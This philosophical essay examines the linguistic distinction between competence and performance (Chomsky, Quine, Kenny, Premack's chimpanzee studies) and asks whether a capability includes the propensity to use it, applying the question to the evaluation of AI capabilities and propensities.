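# Competence, performance, and whether a capability includes the propensity to use it

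## Competence, performance and the question of propensity

The terms competence and performance come from linguistics. Competence is what a speaker knows of a language, and performance is what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have since borrowed the terms for cases where what a system does might differ from what it can do, such as a child who can count but won't, or a computer program that passes an exam for the wrong reasons. What a system can do is now called a capability, and how strongly it tends to do it when it has the chance is called a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the contrast in nearly the same words. The dispute is over how separate the two are. If an animal or a machine never does something of its own accord, one can say either that it has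 the capability but does not use it, or that something is missing from the capability itself.

### Chomsky's distinction

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the American linguist Noam Chomsky defined competence as the speaker-hearer's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of the language in concrete situations. On his account, linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly, never forgets, loses interest or makes a slip, and lives in a community where everyone speaks alike. No such person exists, but only such a person's speech would directly reflect their knowledge. Real speech contains false starts, broken rules and changes of plan halfway through, so linguists, like children learning the language, have to work out from it the rules that speakers have mastered.

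Chomsky was arguing against the linguistics of his day. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Noam Chomsky*, structural linguists searched large collections of speech for patterns, while behaviourists such as the psychologist B. F. Skinner explained speech as a set of trained responses to stimuli. Chomsky objected that a stimulus does not determine what a person says. Someone looking at a painting may remark that it clashes with the wallpaper, or that it hangs too low, or may say nothing. The entry compares his method to that of Galileo and Newton, who learned more about motion from imaginary frictionless planes than they could have from a catalogue of everything that moves. Friction is real, but it is not part of the law of motion, and Chomsky treats memory and attention the same way. He also treats interest this way, so whether a speaker feels like talking is not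 part of competence.

People who have this knowledge mostly cannot state it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Knowledge of Language* contrasts two things that an English speaker called Ruth knows. She knows that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois and will say so if asked. She also knows how the meanings of English sentences work, in the sense that she understands them, but she could not state the theory. Philosophers call this second kind of knowledge tacit. Chomsky expected most knowledge of grammar to be tacit, and he warned that speakers may be wrong about the rules they follow.

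Nested clauses show how competence can exceed performance. In English, a speaker can attach a clause to a noun, so "The pianist has stopped playing" can become "The pianist who the critic praised has stopped playing." Using the rule again on "critic" gives "The pianist who the critic who the students admired praised has stopped playing." Most people get lost in that sentence, though it needs no new rule. It has a definite meaning, which a reader with a pencil can find by matching nouns to verbs from the inside out: the students admired the critic, the critic praised the pianist, and the pianist has stopped playing.

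Chomsky, who used a sentence with the same structure, called such sentences grammatical but unacceptable. Grammaticalness is a matter of competence, while acceptability is a matter of performance and means roughly that people find a sentence natural and understand it at once, without pencil and paper. He attributed the gap to finite memory. The listener has to remember three nouns before reaching the first verb, and every further clause adds another. The difficulty goes away when the same facts are reordered so that the listener doesn't have to hold nouns in memory: "The students admired the critic who praised the pianist who has stopped playing." He also suggested, more speculatively, that a listener has one mental procedure for each kind of phrase and struggles to start it again while it is still running. That would explain why a relative clause inside a relative clause seems worse than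 other sorts of nesting.

An English rule against deep nesting would make speakers' knowledge and behaviour agree after all, but Chomsky argued that no particular rule could exclude the unacceptable sentences. A limit on how often a speaker may apply a rule would miss those that come from several different rules, each applied once. I think the pencil supports him more strongly than this formal point does. Readers learn no grammar by using one and can only keep track of the nouns more easily, yet the sentence becomes readable.

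 Whatever the right account of the rule, the limit that stops the reader moves when the paper arrives.

### Success without competence, failure despite it

Performance can overstate or understate competence. A man who moves his hands above the keys of a self-playing piano appears to play a sonata faultlessly, even though he can't play the piano. A parrot could learn to repeat the sentence about the pianist and the critic without learning any English grammar. Conversely, a fine pianist plays badly after a night without sleep. Another, asked for "the Moonlight", plays the slow first movement of Beethoven's sonata when her host wanted the fast last one, which she could easily have played. A third doesn't play because she dislikes the host.

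The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, make the same point with a student who cheats in an exam and a student who knows the material but fails from nerves. They define competence without the word "knowledge", which some readers would refuse to apply to a machine. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers who study language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) nearly always use the distinction to question good results, and seldom consider that a model may have the competence despite a bad result.

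Both suspicions apply to a recent experiment on such models. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models enough statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" to fix the order of a whole queue, then asked whether the person at one end stood in front of the person at the other. They asked again with some statements reversed ("Bob is behind Amy") and the list reshuffled, which leaves the answer unchanged. With 1,024 people in the queue, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but it answered both versions correctly in only 56.8% of the pairs. The score for the original wording alone would therefore have overstated the model's ability. Jiang and Zhai also point out that a model can get both versions right without working out the order, because a single statement about someone at the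 end of the queue gives the answer.

Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it answers correctly in every wording and at every length. They conclude that a finite test can show that a model fails this condition but never that it meets it. Chomsky would have objected to the condition, because a person who loses track of 1,024 names may still understand "in front of" perfectly well, just as a reader who gets lost in a nested sentence still knows the grammar. Jiang and Zhai's results give this objection some support. A later model, GPT-5.4, averaged 77.1% on the original questions when it had to answer immediately and 99.9% when it could first write out a long chain of reasoning, roughly as a reader might work through the nested sentence with a pencil. But in a separate test with 2,048 names, the same model with the same long reasoning scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0%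 on the reworded version, so the reasoning did not eliminate the errors.

### Four reasons for not acting

Suppose a woman's friends call her a pianist, but nobody in her building has heard her play in the five years since she moved in next door. There are at least four possible explanations, and each would need different evidence.

She may lack the capability, because the friends are mistaken and she never learned. Or she may lack the opportunity, because there is no piano in the flat. In that case she can still play, in an ordinary sense of "can", and a visit to a house with a piano would show it.

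She may also lack access to what she knows. She cannot recall a Schubert sonata she learned as a student, but if someone hums the opening, she can play the rest. David Premack, an American psychologist who taught chimpanzees to use pieces of plastic as words, raised this possibility for animals in *Representational Capacity and Accessibility of Knowledge* (1980). He noticed that many species navigate as if they had a mental map, and asked why some of them might still fail to recognise an actual map of the same ground. The animal might store the information in an unsuitable form, or store it well but be unable to access it for this purpose. Or the experimenter, who belongs to another species, might have drawn the wrong sort of map. Premack also remarked that rats judge the width of a gap sensibly before they jump, but may still have no access to the information that guides the jump.

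Finally, she may lack the inclination. She has a piano and remembers the Schubert, but she is tired of playing it. Millière and Rathkopf give the mirror test as an animal case. An experimenter marks an animal's body and watches whether the animal uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal may fail because it does not recognize the reflection as its own, or because the mark does not bother it.

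The obvious way to tell these explanations apart is to give her what might be missing, such as a piano, a few hummed bars or a fee. If she then plays, she had the capability all along. If she still doesn't play, she may lack the capability, or she may not need the money. If she plays only after a month of lessons, it is hard to say whether the lessons brought back an old skill or built a new one. More than one explanation can also be true at once, and one can cause another. If she doesn't want to play for ten years, her playing will get worse, so a lack of inclination can lead to a lack of capability.

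Regulators use a similar division. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models, lists capabilities, propensities and "affordances", such as access to tools and computing power, as separate possible sources of risk. It lists deception both as something a model may be able to do and as something it may tend to do. It has no separate heading for lack of access to stored knowledge. The Code classes unreliable performance as a propensity, but it could equally be a sign of limited capability, just as a pianist who gets through a piece one time in three could be said not to have fully learned it.

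### Two forms of the question

The question of whether a capability includes the propensity to use it can be constitutive, about whether propensity is part of what a capability is, or evidential, about whether propensity is only a sign that the capability is there.

Suppose someone offers the neighbour a fee to play the Schubert, and she plays it beautifully. Anyone who treated her five silent years only as evidence that she couldn't play can now disregard them. Someone who gives the constitutive answer can still say that she lacks part of the capability her colleague upstairs has, because he plays every evening without being paid.

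Someone who rejects the constitutive answer can still treat disuse as evidence that a capability is missing. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a capable pianist in her position would have been to play. If she lives in a flat without a piano, her silence is almost no evidence. If she lives in a house with a grand piano and a family that begs for music, five years of silence would be hard to explain unless she could not play. She could also lose the skill through lack of practice. That would make playing a cause of the capability, as exercise is a cause of strength, but a cause need not be part of what it produces.

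Chomsky answered both forms of the question for language when he wrote that a speaker's dispositions to respond "may provide evidence" about the underlying mental reality but cannot be the subject matter of linguistics. Descartes had already relied on the evidential link when he inferred that animals have no thoughts from the fact that they never put any into words. Premack's answer was at least partly constitutive, since he took competence to include an animal's innate disposition to exercise it.

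Philosophers who write about ability often take a position between these. On one account, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts for machines, a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it tried. This makes a capability a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that would break if struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. But it is only a disposition to succeed when trying. The account leaves out how often, or whether, the system tries, so a system that never tries can still have the capability.

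Researchers who test AI systems mostly treat capability and propensity as separate quantities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) justifies this on the grounds that more of a capability never reduces success, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong. Given a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, the even chance is worth most on average, at $15. A very timid system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, though both may be able to calculate the averages. Estimates of capability and propensity together predicted success on tasks better than either alone. This is a good practical reason to measure propensity, but it does not answer whether a capability includes the propensity to use it, because the paper defined capability without propensity before measuring anything.

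## Chomsky: competence is knowledge, not the ability to use it

Chomsky separated competence from both the inclination and the ability to speak. On his view, someone may still know English when they cannot speak it, understand it or even think in it. If he is right, a tendency to use English cannot be part of knowing it. Philosophers who oppose him hold that knowing a language consists in being disposed or able to use it.

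### Dispositions and abilities

The philosopher W. V. Quine called a language "a complex of present dispositions to verbal behavior", a phrase Chomsky quotes and rejects in *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, a lecture he gave in Madrid in 1986. An English speaker, for example, is disposed to say "dog" if someone points at one and asks what it is, and to frown at a sentence with its words in the wrong order. Quine's view stays close to the evidence, because children and linguists both have to learn a language from what people say and do. It also makes no claims about hidden rules. The planets move as Kepler's laws predict without using those laws, and English speakers might likewise talk as a grammar predicts without having it in their heads. If two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, Quine thought, a linguist may choose the more convenient one, and there is no further question about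 which one the speaker really uses.

Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Grammars as objects of knowledge*, defends this position with models of the brain as a network of simple connected units. Some of these networks produce behaviour that fits a rule although nothing in the network represents the rule. A grammar could therefore predict speech very well without being one of its causes.

Followers of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein usually speak of abilities instead. For them, to know a language is to be able to speak it, understand it, read it and so on. People judge whether a neighbour knows Spanish by what she can do with it, without examining her brain. In *To Mind via Syntax*, a lecture on Chomsky, the British philosopher Anthony Kenny distinguishes this ability from whatever in her body makes it possible. A thermostat can regulate the temperature of a room because of how its parts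 fit together, but the ability itself has no parts. Kenny suspects that Chomsky, in describing the structure of a speaker's competence, was really describing the structure of whatever physical thing gives the speaker that capacity.

### Why Chomsky rejected both

Chomsky's quickest objection to Quine is that if a language is a set of dispositions to say things, then two people who would say different things in the same circumstances speak different languages, even if they are identical twins with the same history. If one twin would tell a friend that her new curtains are ugly and the other would say nothing out of politeness, nobody would conclude that the twins speak different languages.

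This is a good argument against treating a speaker's propensities as part of the language. But a careful follower of Quine can avoid it by counting only some dispositions, such as what each twin would answer if asked whether a sentence was good English. The blunt twin and the polite one would agree that something is wrong with "the child seems sleeping". Chomsky did not discuss this version in Madrid. He mentioned "many well-known problems" with dispositions and moved on to abilities.

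He also complained that the dispositional view had never led anyone to a discovery about language. People constantly produce and understand sentences that are new to them. The usual explanation was that they do so "by analogy" with familiar ones, which explains nothing until someone says what counts as an analogy. Kenny gives the example of English speakers who can tell at once that "one million, nine hundred and thirty-eight thousand, two hundred and nine" names a number and that a jumble of the same words does not, though they have probably never heard either. They could judge endlessly many number names in this way. It is true that they are disposed to accept the first and reject the second, but saying so only restates what needs explaining. The complaint does not refute Quine, because a disposition can be real before anyone has explained it, as the fragility of glass was.

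Chomsky's first argument against the Wittgensteinians is about a man called Jones, who takes a course in public speaking. Jones gets better at speaking and understanding but learns nothing new about English, so his ability has grown while his knowledge has stayed the same. This argument is weak because a Wittgensteinian can reply that Jones already had the ability that knowing English consists in, and has now gained a second one, the ability to hold an audience. To show that knowledge and ability are different, Chomsky needed a case in which someone loses the ordinary ability to speak and understand but keeps the knowledge.

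### The brain-injury case

*Rules and representations* (Chomsky, 1980) excerpts a book in which he had already described such a case. A person who knows English suffers a brain injury that leaves the language centres untouched but prevents the person from using them to speak, to understand or, let us suppose, even to think. Later the effects wear off, and the person can use English again without having had any lessons or heard any more of it. Did the person know English in the meantime?

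Chomsky thought a person could still know a language after losing all ability to use it. In Madrid he gave a second version of the example, in which a man called Smith loses all use of English to Parkinson's disease and regains it when he takes the drug L-Dopa. The accuracy of the medical details didn't matter to Chomsky, since the case only has to be possible. He pointed out that the drug contains no information about English. The same dose would restore English to an English speaker and Japanese to a Japanese speaker. So Smith must have retained something specific to English throughout the illness.

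As premises and conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. After the injury, the patient does not have the ability to use English.
2. If knowing English is the ability to use English, then anyone who does not have the ability does not know English.
3. The patient does know English after the injury.
4. Therefore knowing English is not the ability to use English.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody in the dispute doubts the second premise. The claim that the patient still knows English has strong support, because the patient did not have to relearn it, which would have taken years. Someone might still insist that the patient lost the knowledge and kept something else. Chomsky replied in a note to the lecture that a theory of language should then be about that something else, and that the same argument shows it is not an ability.

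Real patients are harder to describe than Chomsky's. Broca's aphasia, caused by damage to the front of the brain, leaves people with halting and very sparse speech. In 1973 the neurologist Eric Lenneberg considered it a disorder of speaking, not of language. According to Zimmerer's *Grammatical impairment, historical accidents and silver bullets*, this was the consensus at the time because the patients seemed to understand what people said to them. Chomsky's patient has lost comprehension as well, so the only evidence that his knowledge of English survived is the way his English comes back.

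A stroke patient's impression of having lost their grammar is weak evidence that it was gone, because healthy speakers are poor judges of what grammar they know. In *Aphasia*, a philosopher who had a stroke recalls understanding the world and other people during recovery "without actually knowing any of the grammar or vocabulary". This seems to suggest that the knowledge itself was lost, but the philosopher could understand some speech immediately after the stroke, which is hard to do without any grammar or vocabulary.

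### Kenny's reply and the sleeping footballers

Kenny answered Chomsky in 1984, in a passage that Tsohatzidis quotes at length. Kenny accepted that the patient knew English all along, but argued that we could also say the patient kept the capacity to speak it and was temporarily prevented from exercising it. Since the patient will use the capacity again without having to reacquire it, Kenny found it natural to say that the patient had kept it in between. He wrote that knowledge of English and the capacity to use English have "exactly the same fuzzy edges".

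Kenny therefore holds that the patient still has the ability and has lost only the capacity to exercise it. This loss implies nothing about what the patient knows. If knowing English is having the ability, the patient still knows English, so the case is not a problem for the Wittgensteinian.

Chomsky replied in 1988, much as he had in Madrid two years earlier, that Kenny had invented a second sense of the word "ability". In ordinary English, a man who can no longer speak, understand or think in a language has lost the ability to use it. Kenny said that an ability was still left, which Chomsky called "K-ability". It remains when the ordinary ability is completely gone and stays the same while Jones's ability improves, just as knowledge does. Chomsky concluded that saying knowledge is K-ability is true but uninteresting, because Kenny has only given knowledge another name. He thought this was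 odd for an admirer of Wittgenstein, who blamed much bad philosophy on words taken out of their ordinary use.

Tsohatzidis defends Kenny by showing that the distinction between having an ability and being able to exercise it is an everyday one:

1. Chomsky's reply works only if nobody can have an ability without being able to exercise it.
2. A footballer who is asleep cannot exercise the ability to play football.
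3. The sleeping footballer still has the ability. Otherwise he would lose it every night and acquire it again in an instant every morning, though it takes years of training to acquire.
4. Therefore a person can have an ability without being able to exercise it, and Chomsky's reply fails.

Sleeping people cannot play football, but most people would agree that a sleeping footballer can still play in some reasonable sense. The first premise is the faulty one, and Chomsky rejected it in Madrid. He granted that a swimmer whose arms and legs are bound keeps the ability to swim but cannot exercise it, and said that the patient is "an entirely different kind of case". His argument needs only the narrower claim that the patient has lost the ability.

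Tsohatzidis's reason for his third premise is also doubtful. Even if Chomsky did say that footballers lose their ability every night, he would not have to say that they learn football again every morning. In Madrid he described a cyclist who loses the ability to ride after a brain injury and recovers it when the effects wear off. Chomsky held that the cyclist's know-how includes some inner representation, which survives the injury. If footballers have something similar, it would last through the night, and their ability would come back as soon as they woke up.

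Even so, the footballer is a harder case for Chomsky than the swimmer. The swimmer is held back by a rope, but the footballer is held back by sleep, a state of his own brain that passes without any training, as the patient's did in the 1980 case. If the footballer keeps his ability, Chomsky has to explain why the patient loses his. He could say that sleep is normal and injury is not, or that everyone assumes abilities are for waking life. But a person under anaesthetic is in neither a normal state nor a waking one, and few would say that surgical patients lose the ability to swim during an operation. It is therefore an open question whether the injured man has lost the ability, and Kenny could doubt it without inventing a new sense of the word.

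Kenny's position also has a weakness, which Chomsky noted. Kenny held that the patient would not have kept the capacity if he had never recovered. Imagine two patients with the same injury and the same intact language centres. One recovers on Friday, and the other dies in a car crash on Thursday, a day before he would have recovered. On Kenny's account, the first patient had the capacity to speak English on Wednesday and the second did not, although there was no difference between them that day. It would be better to say that both had it because both were in a state from which speech would return. But then having the capacity depends on the present state of the brain, and Kenny's view becomes close to Chomsky's.

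Chomsky and Kenny still disagree about whether "competence" should name that state or what the state makes possible. McGinn, in *Competence and Performance Multiplied*, sides with Chomsky and compares competence to the molecular structure of a substance, and performance to its chemical reactions. Kenny would reply that this is like confusing the thermostat's parts with its ability to regulate the temperature. The dispute is partly about words, and Chomsky dismissed Kenny's side as "verbal maneuvers". But neither counts propensity as part of competence. A man who can't use English at all still has the whole of what Kenny calls the capacity, so how readily he would speak makes no difference. Of the views in this dispute, only the crude form of Quine's, which the example of the twins refutes, would make a speaker's inclinations part of the language.

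### A child who never uses language

Tsohatzidis also argues against Chomsky with a case of his own. Chomsky's patient speaks English before and after the injury, but if knowing a language has nothing to do with using it, Tsohatzidis reasons, these facts should not matter. So he leaves them out and imagines a child of English-speaking parents who suffers brain damage a few weeks after birth. For ten years the damage prevents the child from speaking, understanding or thinking in any language, though the brain otherwise grows normally. The child dies on its tenth birthday, and a post-mortem finds that its language centres are as well developed as anyone else's.

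1. If knowing a language can be described without any reference to use, then a person with normal language centres knows a language, even if that person has never used one.
2. The child had normal language centres and never used a language.
3. The child did not know any language.
4. Therefore knowing a language cannot be described without any reference to use.

Tsohatzidis thinks Chomsky could deny the third premise, which seems obvious, only by giving "knowledge" a private meaning. Chomsky has good reason to accept that premise and reject the first one instead. He never held that normal brain growth is enough for knowledge of English. Children learn English in the United States and Swahili in parts of East Africa, so a child has to take in some of the language around it. Tsohatzidis's child understood nothing for ten years, and it is hard to see how its brain could have come to contain English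 rather than Swahili. An essay on Chomsky's 1980 book in The New York Review of Books makes a similar point about a feral child, who has the inborn equipment for language but never learns to speak because nothing has triggered it. Chomsky could say that Tsohatzidis's child also had this equipment but knew no language.

One could change the case to meet this reply. Suppose that hearing English had changed the child's brain, so that by the age of ten it differed from a Swahili-speaking child's brain in just the way that English-speaking children's brains do. Then it is no longer obvious that the child knew no English. If a surgeon had repaired the damage on the child's tenth birthday and the child had immediately spoken English, few people would say that the child had learned it during the operation.

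Knowing a language does not seem to require having used it, either. Chomsky imagined a "Spanish pill" that would give knowledge of Spanish to anyone who took it, and he reported that Kenny accepted the idea. If the pill works, a woman who takes it and dies in her sleep that night knew Spanish without ever using it. Kenny could add that she also had the ability to speak it, so the example does not show that knowledge is more than ability.

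In Chomsky's case, the speech before and after the injury serves only as evidence that the patient's English was there all along. When Tsohatzidis removes that speech, he removes the reason for believing that the child had learned anything. A post-mortem is a poor replacement because, as he says himself, no one has yet found a particular set of grammatical rules in a brain.

### Competence without the word "knowledge"

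Much of this quarrel is about whether the patient "knew" English or had the "ability" to use it. Collins (2007), in *Linguistic competence without knowledge of language*, argues that Chomsky's distinction never depended on the word "knowledge". People use many systems when they talk, including grammar, memory, attention, control of the tongue, beliefs about the listener and some wish to say something. Collins takes Chomsky to be singling out one of these systems, competence, to study it apart from the rest. Performance is what all the systems produce together.

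Anatomists do the same with the body. In the interview *The Psychology of Language and Thought*, Chomsky and Rieber (1983) discuss how one can study the visual system separately from blood circulation, although no one could physically pull the two apart. The eyes stop working if the blood supply fails, but we learn nothing from this about how the visual system is built. On Collins's reading, the brain-injury case is similar, because one system is intact while the systems that connect it to speech, understanding and thought have stopped working. A doctor could accept this description without deciding whether the patient "knows" English.

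Other philosophers want to keep the word "knowledge". *Knowledge of grammar as a propositional attitude* (2000) argues that speakers know the principles of their grammar in much the same sense as they know ordinary facts. Cain (2005), in *Confronting Philosophical Objections to Chomskyan Linguistics*, reads Chomsky in roughly this way, as ascribing to speakers mostly unconscious knowledge that something is so. Collins, in *Chomsky, Cognizing, and Tacit Knowledge*, replies that the word does little more than indicate which phenomena the linguist wants to explain, and that the state behind them is neither knowledge of facts nor know-how. Smith (2008) replies to Collins in *What Remains of Our Knowledge of Language* with a compromise that attributes knowledge to the speaker but not to the language system. The speaker has knowledge because they have intuitions about which sentences are right,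 and these intuitions follow what the system contains.

Collins's reading gives the clearest reason for leaving propensity out of competence. The wish to speak and grammar belong to different systems, so a linguist who wants to understand grammar has no more reason to include the wish to speak than to include the muscles of the tongue. But this reading also makes it harder to use Chomsky to settle what a capability is. A grammar can't do anything by itself, and the patient can't order a coffee or follow a joke while he has only his grammar to rely on. If a capability is what a system can do, then competence in Chomsky's sense is necessary for a capability but isn't one itself. Inclination could still be part of a capability even though it isn't part of the grammar.

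### How behaviour can be evidence for competence

If competence can survive the loss of every ability, a linguist might seem able to explain away any behaviour that contradicts a theory of grammar, which would leave the theory with little value. For example, the linguist could blame memory when speakers reject a sentence that the theory allows, or tiredness when they use one that it forbids.

Chomsky treats behaviour as evidence for competence. Chomsky and Rieber discuss critics who accept that a grammar explains people's judgements about sentences but still ask whether it is "psychologically real". These critics want a different sort of evidence, such as how fast people press a button. Chomsky compares them to someone who accepts a theory of fusion in the sun because it explains the light from the surface, and then asks for proof from a laboratory in the sun's interior. He thinks one may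 fairly complain that the evidence is weak or the theory is shallow, but that it makes no sense to call judgements the wrong kind of evidence, however many there are and however well the theory explains them.

Chomsky's examples show how speakers' judgements can count for or against a theory. The sentences "John is eager to please" and "John is easy to please" look alike, but in the first John does the pleasing and in the second someone else pleases John. Chomsky therefore gave them different underlying structures. He then proposed that speakers can form a noun phrase from a sentence only when the phrase matches the underlying structure. This correctly predicts that speakers will accept "John's eagerness to please" and reject "John's easiness to please". If speakers had accepted both, that would have been evidence against the proposal.

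Questions provide another test. English speakers accept "Who do you think won the game?" and reject "Who did you ask what game won?", even if they have never heard a question of either type. Chomsky explained such judgements by a principle that limits the distance between the parts of a sentence that a grammatical operation connects. Linguists can look for the same pattern in other speakers and other languages, and the principle could fail in either case.

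Kenny worried that explaining talk by an inner structure for talking could be empty in a different way, like saying that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He concluded that Chomsky's theory avoids this because it explains how people produce and understand sentences but is supported by their judgements about those sentences. But the philosopher Michael Devitt holds that a grammar describes sentences, not the minds of the people who speak them. If he is right, correctly predicting which sentences are good shows only that the grammar is right about sentences, and we need a further argument to show that it describes anything in the speaker's head. The comparison with the sun does not supply that argument, because everyone already agrees that a theory of fusion is about the sun.

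Linguists also can't blame performance for every failure. Memory is a fair explanation for people's trouble with nested sentences, because the trouble goes away when they have a pencil and paper, but it is much less fair to blame an unnamed weakness that no experiment could relieve. A defender of Chomsky has to say which system interfered and what would happen if it stopped interfering. The brain-injury case meets this standard, because the injury wears off. If the patient had needed ten years of lessons to speak English again, or had woken up speaking Japanese, it would have been a mistake to say that he had known English throughout.

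All of this evidence still comes from use of some kind. To judge that a sentence sounds wrong, people have to hear it, understand it and be willing to answer. Chomsky's patient could not have done this during the months of his injury, and a linguist who met him only then could not have told him apart from someone who had never learned English.

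## Premack: competence is partly a disposition to exercise it

Unlike Chomsky's patient, who keeps his English but cannot use it, David Premack's chimpanzees could use symbols well when a trainer asked them to. They seldom did so otherwise. Premack thought this should worry anyone who credited them with competence in symbols, because he believed a competence includes some tendency to use it.

He said so at a meeting between Chomsky and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget at the Abbaye de Royaumont, near Paris. Piattelli Palmarini, who organised the meeting, dates it to 10–13 October 1975 in *Reflections on Piaget* (2019). The English proceedings are *Language and learning* (Piaget, Chomsky and Piattelli-Palmarini, 1980).

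Piaget believed that children inherit only the general working of intelligence and build the rest by acting on objects. Chomsky believed that they also inherit a faculty specific to language. Premack wanted to identify the abilities that human intelligence depends on and look for them in young infants and other species. An ability that appears too early in life for experience to explain it is probably inborn, so his subject was inborn abilities from the start.

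After describing several tests that his chimpanzees had passed, Premack remarked that competence "means in part an indigenous disposition to exercise the competence". He therefore found it embarrassing that apes showed so little sign of making symbols spontaneously. He gave no argument for this view of competence before turning to the little evidence he had.

### What the chimpanzees did when asked

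Premack credited his chimpanzees with "representational capacity", the ability to judge how a representation relates to the thing it represents. He contrasted them with bees, which dance to show other bees the direction and distance of food. He knew of no evidence that a bee could watch a dance and judge whether it was accurate. A chimpanzee that had learned his plastic words could look at a red card on a green one and answer the question "What is on green?" It could answer such questions even when the cards were no longer there.

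Premack tested how much four chimpanzees remembered about objects by dividing eight kinds of fruit into parts. A chimpanzee received one part, such as an apple seed, and had to choose between two others, such as an apple stem and a pear stem. Apple seeds don't look like apple stems, so the chimpanzee had to remember what belongs to an apple. Sarah, the best pupil, could use every kind of clue, including taste. The other three did best with colour or peel and worst with seeds. When Premack added plastic names to the tests, a fruit's name was as useful to the chimpanzees as the whole fruit, and more useful than a part of it.

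*Teaching Language to an Ape* (Premack and Premack, 1972) describes a test of Sarah's word for apple, which was a blue triangle. Sarah first chose between pairs of features for a real apple, such as red or green and round or square. The Premacks then replaced the apple with the blue triangle, and she made the same choices, in effect describing a blue triangle as red and round. A sceptic could say that she had merely learned to associate the triangle and the colour red with the same fruit. Premack admitted that he would have made less of the result if it had stood alone, but he trusted it because Sarah could do harder things with the words, such as judging that "apple is red" and "red color of apple" mean the same.

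In another test, the chimpanzees saw a whole apple, a gap and a cut apple, and had to fill the gap with a knife, a bowl of water or a pencil. Three of the four chose correctly, even with odd combinations such as an apple with writing on it. Sarah later learned to read such sequences from left to right, so that blank paper followed by marked paper called for a pencil, and the reverse order called for an eraser. She got 40 of 60 new cases right, when guessing among three objects would have given about 20.

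### What they did unasked

The first sign that Sarah used the words for her own purposes came from her mistakes. Early in her training, she had to put up the correct name for a piece of fruit before she could eat it, and she chose the wrong name surprisingly often. Premack and Premack began to suspect that she was naming the fruit she would rather have. They let her choose between real fruits and, separately, between the names of fruits, and her preferences were much the same. She therefore probably made some of her mistakes because she wanted a different fruit, not because she didn't know the names.

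In Premack's main example, Sarah enjoyed trying on hats in front of a mirror. Around the same time, she was solving a puzzle in which she put the eyes, nose and mouth back on a picture of a chimpanzee's face. One day, after playing with the hats, she completed the face correctly, then took the mouth away again, flipped it and laid it where a hat would go. Premack repeated the procedure as an experiment and found that she did this reliably, provided she had seen herself in hats beforehand.

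He connected this with something Sarah had done at about 18 months, before she had any words. A woman wearing a wool skirt came into the nursery. Sarah felt the skirt, then rushed to her bed and stroked her blanket, which was also wool. Premack thought both episodes came from a basic disposition to find or create likenesses between experiences. He saw the same disposition in children who describe their games as they play, and in a husband and wife who tell each other what they did while he was away.

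The hat is modest evidence, and Premack called it a weak example. It comes from one animal, he did not report how many times he repeated it, and Sarah needed the right experience beforehand. But nobody had asked her for a hat, and she made one after the puzzle was finished.

More evidence came up in the discussion after the talk. A participant called Bischof said that children go through a stage of asking "what's that?" and later "why?", and asked whether the chimpanzees had ever asked questions. Premack replied that an animal would sometimes run off with the plastic words in the middle of a lesson and sit where he could hardly reach it. There it would ask itself the questions from the lesson, and some others, and answer them. It was right nearly 100 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent when Premack asked the questions. Another chimpanzee, Elizabeth, was also about 85 per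 cent correct when describing what a trainer was doing. While she waited for the next test, she often did something herself and then described it, always correctly.

Premack made this comparison very informally, in a spoken reply, and did not say how many questions the animals had set themselves or how anyone had recorded the answers. An animal that chooses its own questions can choose easy ones, and Elizabeth also had the advantage of knowing what she was about to do. So the figures don't show that the chimpanzees were more competent when they worked for their own reasons. The stories are better evidence of inclination, because an animal that steals the teaching materials to do more exercises has some disposition to use them.

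Premack may have seen so little of this because his animals lacked the opportunity. He told Bischof that he stuck to a checklist and gave the animals only the words he had chosen for the lesson. Premack and Premack suggest that a chimpanzee might ask where its food was if the food didn't appear one day. They never put Sarah in such a situation, because it was easier to teach her to answer questions than to ask them. According to *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication* (2021), Premack's method also gave less information about communication than sign-language studies, which left apes more room to be flexible and inventive.

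Yet apes that learned signs did not volunteer much either. Terrace (1985), in *In the Beginning Was the "Name"*, reports that the chimpanzee Nim signed mostly when a teacher urged him to. The orangutan Chantek signed spontaneously more often, in 37 per cent of his utterances, but Terrace found no evidence that he used these utterances for anything except requests.

### Knowledge without access

An animal may also fail to use what it knows for reasons unrelated to inclination. Premack asked why an animal that seems to have a map in its head might be unable to use a real one, and suggested three possible reasons.

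Bees, for example, might store information in the wrong form. Premack thought that if a bee's dance conveyed only the food's distance and quality, the bee's gut and taste organs might control the dance with little input from the brain. The bee would then have nothing in its brain for a map to match.

Premack could not say which of these reasons applied to which species. He liked a suggestion by his colleague Randy Gallistel that an animal can use maps or language only if it stores information in at least two forms, such as pictures and something like sentences. An animal that matches a picture to a sentence in its head is already doing something similar to matching a place to a map.

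Premack got an idea for how to study this from a 1932 experiment by Tinklepaugh. An ape stood in the middle of a seven-metre-wide ring of 16 pairs of containers and watched someone hide food in one container of each pair. The hiding places followed no pattern, so the ape probably did best by remembering what it had seen. If the food had always been in the left-hand tin and the right-hand wooden box, the ape could have remembered a rule. With a partial pattern, it might have done both. Premack hoped this would help an animal understand representations, but he conceded he had no direct way to test the idea.

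Premack imagined a simpler test of access for rats. Some rats watch another rat push a marble off a table, and the marble falls into a dish before food appears. Other rats see the marble rise to the ceiling before the food appears. If the first group imitates the rat it watched more often, and novelty does not explain the difference, rats probably have some access to what they know about falling objects. Premack offered weak tests like this to counter an excessive fear of crediting animals with too much.

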